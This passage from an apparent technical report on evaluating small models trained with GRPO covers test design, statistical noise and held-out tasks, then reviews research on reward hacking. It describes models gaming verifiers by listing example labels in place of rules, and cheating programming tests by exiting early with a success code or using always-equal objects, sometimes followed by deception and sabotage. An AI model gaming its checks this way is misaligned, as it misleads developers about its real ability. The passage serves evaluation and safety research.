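| The number inside the tags is right | 96% | 31% |

The developer then trained a model with each rule as the reward and tested each model in two ways. In the first test, the model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and Claude marked the answers. In the second, the model used sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as in training, and the developer used the last-number rule to mark the answers.

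| Reward used in training | Greedy, marked by Claude | Sampled, last number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Right number anywhere | 46.0% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| Number inside the tags | 48.0% | 28.2% |

The score of the model trained with the reward based on the last number rose by 6 points in one test and fell by 14 in the other. The ranking of the three rewards also changed, as the reward based on tags was best with greedy decoding and worst with sampling.

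A possible reason is that GRPO improves the average of many sampled attempts without preventing the single most likely one from getting worse. But the fall from 46% to 32% may be partly chance, because it comes from a single training run and a greedy test of only 50 questions, where it means a drop from 23 right answers to 16. It is clearer that these tests measure different things, so before seeing any results, the developer should choose the one that matches how the model will run in practice.

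The test should also use a different answer extractor from the reward, because it can't reveal the extractor's mistakes if both use the same one. Even standard evaluation code has surprising rules. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), when the reference answer is a letter from A to E and normal extraction doesn't return such a letter, the code for Qwen2.5-Math looks for one in the text.

Developers need to measure a model's score before training as carefully as its score afterwards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template (the standard markers around a user's message) sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen base models. A developer who tests the untrained model with an unsuitable prompt will mistake recovery from that prompt's effect for learning. A fair test uses the best prompt the developer can find for the untrained model, and the same applies to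 any larger model used for comparison.

### Is the gain larger than the noise?

A small test can settle little, as with the text-to-SQL model that FriendliAI hosts, which had plenty of mixed groups but no improvement in accuracy. After GRPO, it answered one fewer of 149 BIRD questions correctly (36.9% to 36.2%) and two more of 200 questions from Spider, another public collection (82.0% to 83.0%).

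The developer rightly treats both changes as noise, but the conclusion that this kind of GRPO adds almost nothing to the accuracy of such queries is stronger than the data allow. The developer puts the noise at about 4 points, which is only one standard error for the BIRD questions. The usual 95% margin is nearly 8 points, so a real gain of 3 points, which would be worth having, could easily have gone unnoticed.

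Comparing the two models question by question is more sensitive than comparing their averages, because only the questions they disagree on affect the result. If they disagree on 10% of questions, a test needs about 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.8 percentage points.

Testing a model in several ways and reporting only the best result can make it seem to have improved when it hasn't. The model card for *sqlpup-394m-sft-grpo*, a 394-million-parameter model that also writes SQL, avoids this by reporting that the gain from GRPO was statistically significant in one of three decoding configurations. With three tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as about 14%, so one significant result in three is weak evidence.

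Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint similarly inflates the measured success rate. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and the developer tests each on 200 tasks. If the errors were independent, the best score would average 56.6%. Neighbouring checkpoints share many errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the final figure should still come from tasks that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

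None of these margins includes the variation between training runs, which a developer can measure only by repeating the training with different random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer trains three times with each of two methods, their average scores must differ by about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. Many of the differences between rewards reported so far are smaller than that.

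### New tasks and old abilities

A held-out test should contain tasks that the model couldn't solve by remembering the training set. Splitting questions at random is often not enough, because two questions about the same database may need nearly the same query. Keeping whole databases, customers or document types out of training gives a better estimate of how the model will do on new ones. A developer's own unpublished tasks are also safer than a public benchmark older than the model, because the model may have memorised the benchmark.

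Testing on new cases can expose exploits that the reward accepts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees labelled examples and must state the rule behind them. Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for a rule and listed the label of each example instead. The checker accepted these lists because it only tested whether the output gave those examples the right labels. Suppose 4, 10 and 16 are labelled "yes" and 7 and 9 are labelled "no". The rule "even numbers" and the list "4, 10 and 16" both fit, but only the rule gives the right label for 22, so a few new examples are enough to distinguish them.

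Tests outside the task show whether training has damaged anything else. The random-reward runs on Olmo 3 are a good argument for using them alongside tests of the task itself. After training on the narrow set, the model would have looked nearly intact on general tests, although it had lost more than half its accuracy at school mathematics. Scores fell on every test when the training set was broad. For a small specialised model, the outside tests should cover what its users will notice, such as whether it still follows formatting instructions, answers in the right language and declines requests it can't fulfil.

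### Does exploitation spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to exploit its reward might only do badly at that one task, or it might also start to behave badly elsewhere. Most of the evidence that bad behaviour spreads comes from models larger than those this report covers.

The best-known work is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which studied Claude models of unpublished size. The researchers gave the models information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded them for passing. The tricks included ending the program early with a code that means success and creating an object that counts as equal to anything. The models learned to cheat and also showed deception and sabotage in situations unrelated to the tests.

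*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found similar effects in open models. One of the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model first trained on documents describing the exploits. Models that learned about the exploits from their prompt gave some of the most extreme individual responses, but some of the document-trained models misbehaved more often overall. In EleutherAI's work, GPT-OSS models with 20 or 120 billion parameters became more likely to use kinds of exploit they had not practised, whether or not the prompt asked them to.

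In all three projects, the researchers deliberately exposed the models to exploits. Ordinary training with a reasonably accurate reward may have no such effect, and a result from December 2026 supports this. Apollo Research and OpenAI had developed a test of whether a model favours its grader's preferences. They train the model on invented documents in which graders prefer one style of Python and another authority, such as the user, prefers a different one, then check which style the model writes. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied this test to published pre- and post-RLVR versions of Olmo 3 (a model family with 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes). It did not reproduce the shift towards the grader that Apollo Research and OpenAI had found.

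This doesn't contradict the result for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, because that model had learned to exploit its reward, while the published Olmo 3 had only been through ordinary training. The two tests also measure different behaviour. Model families may differ too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting its reward even after researchers had prepared it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist.

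None of this work covers models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the risk for them is unknown. A model that only writes queries for a read-only database has few opportunities to do harm, but one that can edit files or send messages has more. If such a model's training run ever contained an exploit, its developer should test it with kinds of planted shortcuts that it did not meet in training.
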